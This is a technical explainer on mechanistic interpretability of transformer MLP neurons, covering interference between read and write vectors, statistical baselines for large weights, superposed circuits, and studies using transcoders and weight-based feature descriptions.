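Learned directions can interfere more on average because a model may protect some of them more than others. If GPT-2 small gave 100 pairs of neurons a dimension each, with no interference, the other 2,972 pairs would have to share the remaining 668 dimensions. The minimum sum of squared unintended weights would then rise from 9,216 to about 10,250. This could still be worthwhile if those 100 connections matter more than the rest. Borobia and colleagues prove that the excess over the minimum depends entirely on how unevenly the directions share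 the space.

### When the minimum doesn't apply

The bound assumes that each earlier neuron sends a separate signal to a different later neuron. A real MLP layer might need far fewer separate signals. If only 700 neurons in a layer send signals to a particular later layer, 768 dimensions are enough to keep those signals apart, although other layers' outputs still share the same stream. Also, if a hundred neurons send the same signal to the same later neurons, they can all write in one direction, and the overlap between them is intended.

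The bound also depends on the weight between partners being 1, because it limits the ratio of unintended to intended weights. Borobia and colleagues take the three directions at 120 degrees and shrink the read vectors to a tenth, a twentieth and a twentieth of their length. The largest unintended weight falls to 0.05, a tenth of the supposed minimum. But the intended weights fall to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, so each later neuron's unintended weights are still half as large as its intended one.

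A model may well have reason to use smaller weights. Suppose the activations of all 3,072 neurons vary independently with a variance of 1, and each later neuron's input should match its partner's activation. With intended weights of 1, the total squared error is at least 9,216. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readers reduce this by a factor of n/d, here four, to 2,304. These readers shrink every weight to a quarter, including the intended ones, and three quarters of the remaining error comes from the intended weights being below 1. So we can't expect the connections that a model uses to have a cosine near 1.

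Shi and colleagues also stress that such bounds apply to linear readers and don't limit the error after a nonlinearity. In the first example, the unintended weights are as large as the bound requires, but the ReLU removes their effect completely when one neuron is active.

### A baseline from the model's own weights

Most models use some directions of the stream much more than others, so trained read and write vectors don't point in random directions. If two layers both use the same directions, all of their neurons will overlap more. In the extreme case where both layers use the same 100 of the 768 dimensions evenly, the standard deviation of the cosines would be 0.1 and the largest would be about 0.5. A cosine of 0.3 would then mean little, although it is more than eight standard deviations from zero by the simple baseline. Similarly, if every write vector and every read vector has a cosine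 of 0.3 with the same direction, this shared component adds 0.09 to every cosine between them.

Cai and colleagues suggest using the closest pair in a set of vectors to test whether the set is spread evenly in all directions. By this test, a largest cosine well above 0.19 in GPT-2 small would be evidence that the directions aren't random. It wouldn't show that the model uses the connection between this pair of neurons, because the whole layer's vectors could be concentrated in some directions.

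Let M_r be the average of *rrᵀ* over the later layer's unit read vectors, and M_w the average of *wwᵀ* over the earlier layer's unit write vectors. These matrices describe how much each layer uses each direction. The mean square of all the weights in V is exactly the trace of M_r M_w. If both layers use all directions equally, this is 1/d. If they use the same *k* directions equally, it is 1/k, and if they use entirely separate ones, it is zero. The mean square therefore measures only how much the two layers' directions overlap as a whole. Finding individual connections requires checking whether some weights are larger than this overlap would produce.

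That requires a comparison set of weights that keeps the overall overlap but removes any relation between individual neurons. Some obvious ways to make one don't work well:

| Method | What it keeps | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the neurons | Everything | V contains the same numbers in a different order |
| Shuffle the entries within each write vector | Each vector's length | It removes the directions that the layers share |
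| Rotate all write vectors together at random | Their lengths and the angles between them | It also removes the directions that the layers share |
| Draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance | The directions that the layers share | The lengths change unless we reset them |

The last method is the most useful, and mixing the real vectors gives nearly the same result without assuming a normal distribution. There doesn't seem to be a standard recipe for neuron weights, but this one would be reasonable. We prepare the weights as before and scale every read and write vector to length 1. We subtract the average write vector from each write vector and put the results into a matrix with one column per neuron. We then multiply this matrix on the right by a random orthogonal matrix, which turns every column into a random mixture of all the columns and leaves the covariance practically unchanged.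 Finally, we add the average back, scale each mixture to length 1 again, and compute its cosines with the real read vectors.

Repeating the mixing perhaps a hundred times for each pair of layers shows how many large cosines to expect by chance. If 4,000 real cosines are above 0.25, and an average of 1,000 are after mixing, about a quarter of the 4,000 could be due to the layers' shared directions. If the largest real cosine is no greater than the largest one after mixing, there is no reason to single it out. The comparison is also worth doing separately for each later neuron, because a neuron that reads a heavily used direction will have large weights from neurons almost everywhere in the earlier layers.

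In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used a simpler baseline for attention heads. They measured how strongly each head in one layer was connected to each head in the next, and subtracted the average value for random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs had values well below that average, although the software error mentioned earlier affected these numbers. Their baseline corrects for the size of the matrices but not for directions that many heads share.

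Even a weight far above any of these baselines may be interference. In the toy models of superposition, training often placed two features in exactly opposite directions, which gives them a cosine of −1. This adds little error if the features rarely occur together. Comparing a weight with a baseline can show that training shaped it, but not that the model uses it, because training may leave an overlap in place when it does little harm. The comparison can also miss connections that the model does use, if their weights are small or if the neurons at either end mix several meanings.

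### How errors grow over several layers

The discussion so far covers only interference between one layer and the next. In a deep network, a neuron that responds incorrectly affects the neurons after it, and their errors affect later ones. Researchers have studied this in networks whose weights they set by hand, so they knew exactly which signals should be there.

The construction fits *T* small, independent circuits, each an MLP with *c* neurons per layer, into a single MLP with *N* neurons per layer. The circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, so they must share its neurons. Each circuit neuron uses several neurons of the large network, and any two circuits overlap as little as possible. Only a small number *z* of circuits can be active at once. These networks have no residual stream.

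In the first layer, signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones that share neurons with them. This error is about √(zc/N), and it doesn't accumulate in the inactive circuits, because the flat part of the ReLU resets them at every layer. But what has leaked into the inactive circuits comes back to the active ones in the next layer. By layer *l*, this causes an error of about

√((l − 1) z T c² / N²)

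in the active circuits. It grows with the total number of circuits, active or not, because the weights of an inactive circuit are still in the network and still pass on whatever leaks into them. A toy model with a single layer of computation never shows this error, since it first appears in the second layer.

If the ReLU didn't reduce the errors, they would be multiplied by about √(Tc/N) at every layer, which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have to share neurons. Even with this reduction, the number of circuits that fit can only grow roughly with the square of the network's width, whereas the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially if nothing has to compute with them.

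A numerical test gave worse results than the formula predicted. The test network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each, so the circuits needed more than twice as many neurons as each layer had. At each layer, an active circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by a fixed angle, five times in a row. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

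When one circuit was active, the average circuit did better than guessing for the first four rotations. When up to three were active, it did so for the first three. The worst circuits failed sooner. All 557 circuits worked for two rotations when one was active, and for one rotation when two were active. When three were active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

In theory, the mean squared error should have grown in proportion to depth. For a single active circuit, the researchers' more exact formula gives an error of only about 0.03 at the fifth rotation, but by then the average circuit did no better than guessing. The formula assumes that errors stay too small to activate neurons that should be off. Larger errors activate some of these neurons, which let more noise through and so activate still more. The researchers call this a seizure. It seems to start in the part of each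 inactive circuit that records whether the circuit is on, where errors above 0.25 get through to the next layer.

One of the researchers says that the theory works when Tc²/N² is below about 0.004. In the test it was 0.009. With N = 1,000 neurons and c = 4 neurons per circuit, this limit would allow T = 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. Wider networks should do better. If the same limit holds for 10,000 neurons, they could contain 25,000 circuits of this size, ten times as many as without sharing. The circuits in the test were also more demanding than much of what a language model does, since errors have little time to build up when looking up a fact takes only one or two layers.

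Trained transformers keep earlier outputs in the residual stream and may handle noise differently. The researchers expect their results to carry over to these models only if the circuits are placed differently. They also point out that several neurons together can form a flat region that suppresses noise, so a network doesn't need to keep most of its neurons inactive the way this one does.

Still, they tentatively predict that each circuit in a trained network will use only a small share of the neurons, because any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. In a preliminary experiment, toy models with one layer of computation learned such sparse connections only when the researchers added noise to the input. If language models do the same, the connections they use should be concentrated in relatively few large weights, which a search for weights above the baseline has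 a reasonable chance of finding. If language models instead spread a connection over many neurons, each of its weights might be no larger than those that arise by chance.

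## What the strongest neuron-to-neuron weights show in language models

Trained language models contain far more large neuron-to-neuron weights than random directions would produce. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed the cosine for all 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later MLP neuron in GPT-2 small, after folding in the normalisation gains and centring the vectors. Most of the cosines follow the random distribution closely, but there are many more large ones:

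| Absolute cosine above | Expected from random directions | Found in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 55,991 |
| 0.30 | practically none | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

The largest cosine is 0.89, while random directions would give a maximum of about 0.22. Wang found similar patterns in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models of several sizes. In Pythia 6.9B, the largest cosine is 0.78, while cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016.

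Wang defines a wire as a neuron pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. In GPT-2 small, only about one pair in 300,000 is a wire, and at least 93% of neurons outside the last layer have no wire to a later layer.

Directions that many neurons share could account for some of these large cosines. Wang's results show that read vectors are not spread evenly. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the percentage of neurons that read the token embeddings' directions more than chance is 88 points higher than the percentage that read them less than chance. In the first layer, the difference is 8 points. But if all layers used the same 100 dimensions evenly, about 13% of cosines would be above 0.15, and Wang found only 0.08%. Crowding across all neurons therefore can't explain the large cosines, though a small group of neurons that use the same few directions might. Wang's expected counts assume random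 directions, so they can't test this explanation. Comparing the wires with mixtures of the real write vectors, as in the previous section, would show how many are still unusual.

On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This shows that the neurons are in use and tend to vary together, but not that the earlier one affects the later one. If neuron A reads and writes the same direction, and a later neuron B also reads it, both will respond whenever that direction is present in the stream, and would do so even if A wrote nothing. An absolute correlation also leaves out the sign, so it can't show whether neurons with a negative weight between them tend to vary in opposite directions. Wang describes the map as showing potential connections and says that its neuron-level structure remains largely untested.

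### Neurons that write the direction they read

Neurons like A are common. Kearney came across them while looking for connections between layers for an MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (2023). Kearney computed the cosine between every write vector and every read vector in GPT-2 medium and in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. The comparison included pairs in the same layer and pairs in which the reading neuron is in the earlier layer.

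Kearney expected each layer's write vectors to align best with read vectors in the next few layers, but for most layers the best match was in the same layer. Histograms in the thesis compare each write vector's largest alignment with any read vector in its own layer to its largest with any in the next layer. The values within a layer peak much higher, although the thesis gives no averages. If directions were random, a write vector's largest cosine with the 4,096 read vectors in any one layer of GPT-2 medium would be about 0.12.

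To make the plots across layers readable, Kearney included only write vectors whose alignment with some read vector in the network is at least 0.4. This threshold is far above chance, but a neuron can meet it through a match in its own layer and have no strong connection to any neuron in a later layer.

All neurons in an MLP layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so a match within a layer isn't a connection. It instead shows what the layer does to the directions it reads. Kearney found that many neurons have a write vector closely aligned with their own read vector, and calls them preserve neurons if the two vectors point the same way and erase neurons if they point in opposite ways. The thesis presents both kinds as discoveries, although Elhage and colleagues had described the erasing kind in 2021.

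For example, a ReLU neuron might have no bias, a read vector of length 1, and a write vector that is −0.8 times its read vector. If the stream has a value of 3 along the read direction, the neuron adds −2.4 and leaves 0.6. If the value is −3, the neuron stays inactive and the value doesn't change. An erase neuron of this kind can therefore clear a direction only when the stream's value along it is positive.

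Kearney used text from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, to test a few erase and preserve neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0), which seemed to have the highest percentage of them. Adding an erase neuron's output to the residual stream narrowed the spread of values along the neuron's read vector and moved them closer to zero. The MLP layer's input and total output along that vector were only somewhat correlated, and removing the erase neuron raised the correlation substantially. Adding a preserve neuron's output widened the spread. The layer's input and total output along a preserve neuron's read vector were highly correlated, and removing the neuron eliminated or even reversed the correlation.

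Some of this follows from the weights, because a neuron that writes against its read vector must reduce a positive value along that vector whenever it is active. The correlations are more informative because they show that one neuron can have a substantial effect along its direction despite the thousands of other neurons in the layer. Kearney suggests that erase neurons remove information the model no longer needs and that preserve neurons protect features from interference. This is plausible, but the tests cover few neurons and don't measure whether any later neurons or predictions depend on those neurons.

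Erase neurons do affect connections between other neurons, because one in a layer between two connected neurons can remove most of the signal, as neuron E does in the earlier example.

Gerstner and Schütze compared read and write vectors within individual neurons in 12 gated models, so their results don't measure connections between layers either. They counted a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a match and sorted neurons into six classes. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11, up to half do.

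More than 80% of these Llama neurons belong to one class, which Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment. In these neurons, the write vector is similar to the linear input vector but not to the gate vector. When the gate is open, the neuron strengthens the stream's value along its linear input vector, whether that value is positive or negative. Neurons that weaken what they read are typical of late layers in these models, but in GPT-2 they are mostly in earlier layers, according to results from Gurnee and colleagues. Kearney's findings on GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to where such neurons are in newer models.

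A neuron's class doesn't fully determine what it does either. One neuron in OLMo-7B has weights that should weaken the prediction "again", but it strengthens that prediction in some contexts where "again" is a plausible next word. This happens because the gate's nonlinearity returns small negative values for slightly negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze left ablation experiments to future work.

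### Many inputs to one neuron

A later neuron might respond to a combination of earlier outputs, none of which has a very large weight on its own. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such combinations in GPT-2 small. Vector symbolic architectures are computing schemes that represent a set of concepts as the sum of nearly perpendicular vectors. If GPT-2 works similarly, a neuron's read vector should resemble the sum of a few vectors that earlier parts of the model write.

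The candidates were the token embeddings, the output vectors of earlier attention layers, and the write vectors of earlier MLP neurons. For each neuron, a greedy search went through the candidates most similar to the read vector in order and kept those that brought the sum closer to it. The search added the vectors without weights, because a weighted sum of enough nearly perpendicular vectors can match any vector.

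In the middle layers, 30–50% of neurons had a sum with a cosine of at least 0.3 to their read vector. In the first and last layers, most neurons did. Most sums contained up to 40 vectors.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because the search covered so many vectors. A neuron in the seventh layer has about 74,000 candidates: 50,257 token embeddings, 18,432 MLP neurons and 5,376 attention output vectors. If these were random vectors of equal length, the five closest to the neuron's read vector would have an average cosine of about 0.15 with it, and their sum would have a cosine of 0.31. The sum of the closest 40 would have a cosine of about 0.6.

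The true chance level is probably lower, because many token embeddings are similar, so the real candidates cover fewer directions than random vectors would. Running the same search on artificial read vectors, made by mixing the real ones, would give a fair comparison. Without one, we can't infer much from a match of 0.3 about whether the model uses those connections. The 30–50% figure also doesn't separate matches that depended on earlier MLP neurons from those that depended on token embeddings or attention.

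One match is much too strong to be explained by searching many candidates. The read vector of neuron 2537 in layer 1 has a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of just two reversed write vectors, those of neurons 2977 and 1993 in layer 0. A pair chosen from this many random vectors would reach no more than about 0.3. If the two write vectors are equally long and at right angles, their cosines with the read vector average −0.64, which would be typical of wires in Wang's census.

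Because the weights are negative, neuron 2537 receives less input when either of the other two is active. Knittel and colleagues interpret it as responding when neither is active. The weights between these neurons don't show what activates neuron 2537 then, which could be its bias or some other input.

The researchers also proposed a longer circuit, in which neuron 1321 in layer 7 combines the outputs of two first-layer neurons and passes the result to a neuron in the last layer. When they set the output of neuron 1321 to zero, the score for "to" fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". The neuron therefore affects the prediction in the first context, but the experiment doesn't test its connections to the other three neurons, because the researchers measured only the model's final scores.

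Two of the same researchers, Knittel and Pfister, later tested how many inputs an MLP neuron needs in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B (*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, 2026). They split each neuron's pre-activation into the contributions of earlier neurons and attention outputs, and ranked these inputs by how much each contribution varies across texts. They then kept the highest-ranked inputs and replaced the rest with their averages.

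With 5% of inputs left, the altered pre-activation was still higher for a randomly chosen active case than for an inactive one more than 90% of the time in most layers. With a random 25% of the inputs left, the figure was lower, at about 70–86% in the middle layers.

But a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 43,008 possible inputs from earlier neurons and attention, so even 5% of them is about 2,150, slightly more than the number of wires in the whole model. With only 1% of inputs left, only the first layer lost little accuracy. The true numbers may be lower, since a better ranking might need fewer inputs and many of them are inactive at any one time. Even so, most neurons seem to depend on many moderate weights, and their one or two strongest connections probably explain only part of their behaviour.

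The weights are still useful for finding the inputs that matter. Ranking inputs by the size of the dot product alone worked nearly as well as the full score in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, large and XL, but clearly less well in GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Qwen also needed more inputs than the two smaller GPT-2 models when Knittel and Pfister reduced the inputs in all layers at once. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron stopped outperforming a single ranking for all neurons when 5–10% of inputs were left in those GPT-2 models, and when 15–25% were left in Qwen.

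Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 2024, is the newest model in any of these studies. Nobody seems to have published counts of neuron-to-neuron weights in gated models, or in the much larger models of 2025 and 2026, so we don't know whether wires are as common in them as in GPT-2.

### Checking one pair

To find out whether a large weight matters, we can start with the texts that activate each neuron. These should include texts that activate it moderately, because the strongest activations alone can give a misleading picture of a polysemantic neuron. The direct path stays at one token position, so we compare the two neurons' activations on the same tokens. If the weight is positive, the later neuron should tend to be more active when the earlier one is. If it is negative, as for neuron 2537, the later neuron should be active mainly when the earlier one isn't. Tokens that activate only one of the two neurons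 are especially useful, because they show how far each can vary without the other.

The next step is to replace the earlier neuron's activation with its average, but only in the later neuron's input. An average is better than zero because it keeps the constant part of the contribution, which the later neuron's bias may depend on. This lowers the later neuron's pre-activation by

(aᵢ − āᵢ) Vⱼᵢ / s

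where āᵢ is the earlier neuron's average activation and *s* is the scale from the unaltered run. Suppose the weight is 2, the scale is 4, and the earlier neuron has an activation of 3 and an average of 0.5. The pre-activation then falls by 1.25. If it was 0.8 before, it is now −0.45, and a ReLU neuron would become inactive. If it was 6, the connection makes little difference on this token.

We then make the same replacement in the stream itself, recompute the layers in between, and measure the later neuron again. If its pre-activation falls by only 0.3 instead of 1.25, other components have made up for most of the loss, perhaps because an erase neuron had been removing part of the signal. If it falls by much more than 1.25, the earlier neuron also affects the later one through other routes.

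As a control, we can ablate other neurons in the earlier neuron's layer that have similar activations and equally long write vectors, but whose weights to the later neuron are close to zero. If ablating them changes the later neuron just as much, we have learned little from the large weight. For a gated neuron, we measure the gate and the linear input separately.

A connection can pass these tests on some texts and fail them on others. For example, if the earlier neuron responds to both legal terms and German names, ablating it might affect the later neuron only on legal terms. An average over all texts would then understate the effect on legal terms and wrongly suggest an effect on German names.

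## Replacing neurons with features, and the interference that remains

A weight between two polysemantic neurons can combine several connections in one number. Suppose an earlier neuron responds to both legal text and Korean. Its write vector is 0.8 times a "legal text" direction plus 0.6 times a "Korean" direction. A later neuron's read vector is 0.7 times the same "legal text" direction plus 0.7 times a "recipes" direction. All three directions have length 1. Korean and recipes have a cosine of 0.1, and the other pairs are at right angles. The weight between the neurons is then the sum of four products:

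| | to legal text (0.7) | to recipes (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| from legal text (0.8) | 0.56 | 0 |
| from Korean (0.6) | 0 | 0.042 |

The total is 0.602 regardless of what activated the earlier neuron. If a Korean weather report activates it at 1, the later neuron's input rises by 0.602, just as it would for an English contract. The legal direction contributes 0.56 of that, although the report has nothing to do with law. The Korean part of the write vector contributes only 0.042.

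In general, let the write vector be a sum of feature directions *fₖ* with coefficients αₖ, and the read vector a sum of directions *gₗ* with coefficients βₗ. The weight is

V = Σₖ Σₗ αₖ βₗ (fₖ · gₗ)

If each neuron mixes five features, the sum has 25 terms, and we can't recover them from the total. The terms can also cancel. With a read vector of 0.6 "legal text" minus 0.8 "Korean", the weight in the example would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

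A model can still separate the two meanings by using several neurons. Suppose a second earlier neuron is active only on legal text and writes 0.8 "legal text" minus 0.6 "Korean". Its weight to the original later neuron is 0.518. The later neuron then receives 1.12 on legal text, where both earlier neurons are at 1, but only 0.602 on Korean text, where the second is inactive. With a ReLU and a bias of −0.7, it would be active on legal text and inactive on Korean text, which we couldn't tell from either weight alone.

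Real neurons can respond to a wider mix of inputs than the one in the example. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### From neurons to features

One remedy would be to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing fewer neurons to be active, sometimes only one at a time. That eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

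They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

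The alternative is to leave the model as it is and look for features in its activations. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion samples of the model's MLP activations and split its 512 neurons into 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the one with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. One of the researchers rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12, meaning he had a confident and specific hypothesis.

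To connect features in different layers, we need them on both sides of the MLP's nonlinearity. The autoencoder's features are combinations of neuron activations, which come after the nonlinearity, so no fixed weight leads from the residual stream to one of these features. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole layer. We run the model on a large amount of text, record what each MLP layer receives (*x*) and what it adds to the stream (*y*), and train a wider network to predict one from the other:

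c = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

y ≈ W_dec c + b_dec

The vector *c* holds the activations of the transcoder's features. Training reduces the error in *y* while keeping most features inactive on any token. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features per layer. On average, 70 to 88 features are active per token in each of layers 0 to 7, and 13 to 41 in each of layers 18 to 25.

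Each feature has an input vector, which is a row of W_enc, and an output vector, which is a column of W_dec. We compute the weight between two features as we did for neurons, using the earlier feature's output vector as the write vector and the later feature's input vector as the read vector.

In the example, ideal transcoders would have separate "legal text" and "Korean" features in the earlier layer and separate "legal text" and "recipes" features in the later one. If the features' vectors are the directions themselves, the weight is 1 between the two legal features, 0.1 from Korean to recipes, and 0 for the other two pairs. A Korean weather report activates only the Korean feature, so it no longer affects the later layer through the legal connection.

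In practice, transcoders and autoencoders only approximate the layer. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with their autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. An autoencoder with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. Connections that depend on what the features fail to capture don't appear in the weights between features.

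The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. A single connection involving the base64 feature in the smaller dictionary could become three in the larger one, so counting a model's connections between features makes little sense without specifying the dictionary.

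### Weight superposition

The weight of 0.1 between Korean and recipes remains when features replace neurons, because it comes from the overlap of two directions in the residual stream. The transcoder's input and output vectors have as many dimensions as the stream, no matter how many features the transcoder has. In Gemma-2-2B, about 16,000 features per layer share 2,304 dimensions, or about seven features per dimension, compared with four neurons per dimension. The limit on how far a model can reduce unintended weights is therefore slightly stricter for features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* makes the general point that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through too few dimensions.

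A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) shows how one connection can create others. Suppose each feature in one layer has an ideal weight to each feature in a later layer. The features share neurons, so the model must implement these weights through the weight matrix between the neurons. Let *uᵢ* be the direction of earlier feature *i* across its layer's neurons, and *vⱼ* the direction of later feature *j*. The ideal weight W*ⱼᵢ then adds the matrix W*ⱼᵢ vⱼuᵢᵀ to the connections between the neurons.

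To read off the weight from another earlier feature *k* to another later feature *l*, we multiply the matrix by their directions. The connection from *i* to *j* contributes

W*ⱼᵢ (vₗ · vⱼ)(uₖ · uᵢ)

to this weight, even if the ideal weight from *k* to *l* is zero. If the model needs a connection of 1 from *i* to *j*, the two earlier features have a cosine of 0.3 and the two later ones have a cosine of 0.2, it also gets a connection of 0.06 from *k* to *l*. Connections that share an end interfere more. The weight from *k* to *j* would be 0.3, and the weight from *i* to *l* would be 0.2.

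This kind of interference can be useful. If features *i* and *k* should both excite *j* with a weight of 1, each connection adds 0.3 to the other, so the model could use smaller weights for both. Olah notes this possibility and contrasts it with interference between features, which always seems harmful.

The formula describes crowding among the neurons. The residual stream also limits the rank of the matrix between two MLP layers, so a model may not be able to build the sum of all these terms exactly.

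Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this problem "weight superposition" and the resulting unwanted weights "interference weights". They stress that interference weights are real connections in the model. If the Korean feature is active, the recipes feature does receive a small input. But that connection serves no purpose in the model, so including it in a description of how the model works would be misleading. They suggest that alignment research can ignore interference weights, though they aren't fully convinced. One reason for caution is a hypothesis they mention, that interference weights help cause adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail).

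### Signs of interference in a trained model

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with only one MLP layer, so it has no weights between MLP layers. They instead computed the weight from each feature to the score of each token in the vocabulary. These connections also pass through the residual stream, so interference should affect them similarly.

For the Arabic feature, most tokens have weights in a broad peak around zero. A much smaller peak on the far right contains tokens used to write Arabic. We could draw a line between the two peaks and treat everything to its left as interference.

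This doesn't work for the base64 feature, because its two peaks overlap. Part of the overlap may be useful. For example, "fr" is a common abbreviation for French but could also be part of a base64 string. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model raises its score only modestly because "fr" may already have a higher score for other reasons. A modest weight can therefore be either useful or interference, so no threshold on size would separate the two.

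The researchers also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, and matched the features whose activations were most similar. The activations of the two models' Arabic features have a correlation of 0.91, but the features' weights to tokens have a correlation of only 0.23. If each set of weights consisted of a shared part plus independent noise of the same size in both models, the shared part would account for 23% of the variance. The shared part seems to be mostly the Arabic tokens, which have large weights in both models.

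A more extreme case is a pair of features that respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their weights are negatively correlated. The only token with a large weight in both models is the full stop that comes next. Bricken and colleagues found such disagreements throughout the two sets of features.

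These results are good evidence that many of the weights don't matter to the task, since two models learned nearly the same feature with different values for those weights. They are weaker evidence that a lack of dimensions caused the differences. As Bricken and colleagues point out, a feature's effect on a token may not matter if other parts of the network have already made that token implausible. Training would then leave that weight wherever it happened to be, even if the residual stream had plenty of spare dimensions. The two models matched much more closely when the researchers compared only the weights to tokens that actually came next, multiplied by the features' activations.

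Olah and colleagues reproduced both patterns in a toy model that has to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. Its histogram of weights has a large central peak with a tail of useful weights. When they trained the model twice, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. They stopped these runs early because that matched the language model better. With longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights became more structured, but still differed. The experiment shows that crowding can produce these patterns, but not that it causes them in a language model, and the researchers ask readers to treat their claims with low confidence.

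We could make the same comparison for MLP-to-MLP connections. We would train two copies of a model with several layers, match features between the copies by their activations in both an earlier and a later layer, and check which weights connecting the two layers' features agree across the copies. Neither study did this, so the evidence from comparing two models covers only connections to the output.

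### Reading only the largest weights

The largest weights might be reliable even if size doesn't perfectly separate useful weights from interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues test a version of this idea with WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features by the tokens that activate them. They assume that a weight indicates a meaningful connection only if it is an outlier, much larger than the rest.

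WeightLens multiplies each feature's input vector by the token embeddings and keeps the tokens with unusually large weights as candidates. It then computes the weights to the feature from all features in each earlier layer, keeps the earlier features whose weights are more than three standard deviations from the mean, and adds the tokens that describe them to the candidates. Finally, it runs each candidate through the model on its own and discards the ones that don't activate the feature.

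The last step is necessary because the threshold for earlier features isn't very strict. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,000 features in each earlier layer would exceed it by chance, so a feature in layer 20 would have around 440 such inputs. The thresholds for token embeddings are stricter, at 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma and Llama, so only one or two tokens would exceed them by chance.

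WeightLens found at least one token that passed the final test for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lower in the middle layers, where many features respond only to specific contexts. A language model judged the descriptions of about 250 Gemma features per layer. WeightLens's descriptions were generally clearer and better at predicting what activates a feature than descriptions based on the texts that activate it most. But they more often missed other things the feature responds to.

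These percentages don't measure how many feature-to-feature weights are meaningful. A token may be on the list because of its embedding rather than an earlier MLP feature. Even if it came from an earlier feature's description, the final test shows only that the token activates the later feature, which it could do through attention or directly through its embedding. Testing the connection would have required removing it and checking whether the later feature's activation fell.

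One of their cases comes closer to evidence for a connection between MLP layers. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to variants of the word "all". The tokens with the largest direct weights to it, "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", seem random, and none of them activates it. But a feature in layer 18 also has a very large weight to it, and that feature's own largest token weights are from "All", "all" and "ALL".

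The researchers then traced what activated the layer 20 feature on the prompt "The team completed all". The embedding of "all" contributed 8.91 and the layer 18 feature contributed 8.03. The feature-to-feature weight had therefore revealed a major input that the largest token weights did not. Despite its large contribution, "all" wasn't among the strongest tokens by direct weight. This may be because the trace includes routes through attention heads, which direct weights leave out.

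A second earlier feature, in layer 16, was also a strong input both in the weights and on this prompt. This agreement supports the assumption about outliers, but it comes from one feature on one prompt. The researchers say they can't guarantee that these connections appear whenever a text contains "all".

Other large weights are harder to explain. A feature in layer 21 responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially their larvae, but one of its strongest inputs by weight is a feature for questions and FAQ-like text. A feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots. It has a large weight from a layer 2 feature that responds to "plots" and "plotted", which looks sensible, but neither word activates the layer 3 feature on its own, so WeightLens discards them. The connection might matter only when the surrounding text is code, but we can't determine this from the weights.

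### Splitting neurons without running the model

Transcoders require a lot of text and computing power to train, and their features depend on both. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* proposes ROTATE, a method that splits individual neurons into simpler parts using only the model's weights.

ROTATE starts from a pattern in neurons that other researchers had linked to single concepts. Multiplying such a neuron's write vector by the model's output matrix gives a few tokens very high or low scores and leaves most others near the average. Kurtosis measures how pronounced this pattern is. The median single-concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

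For a neuron's read or write vector *w*, ROTATE searches for a rotated version *v* that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

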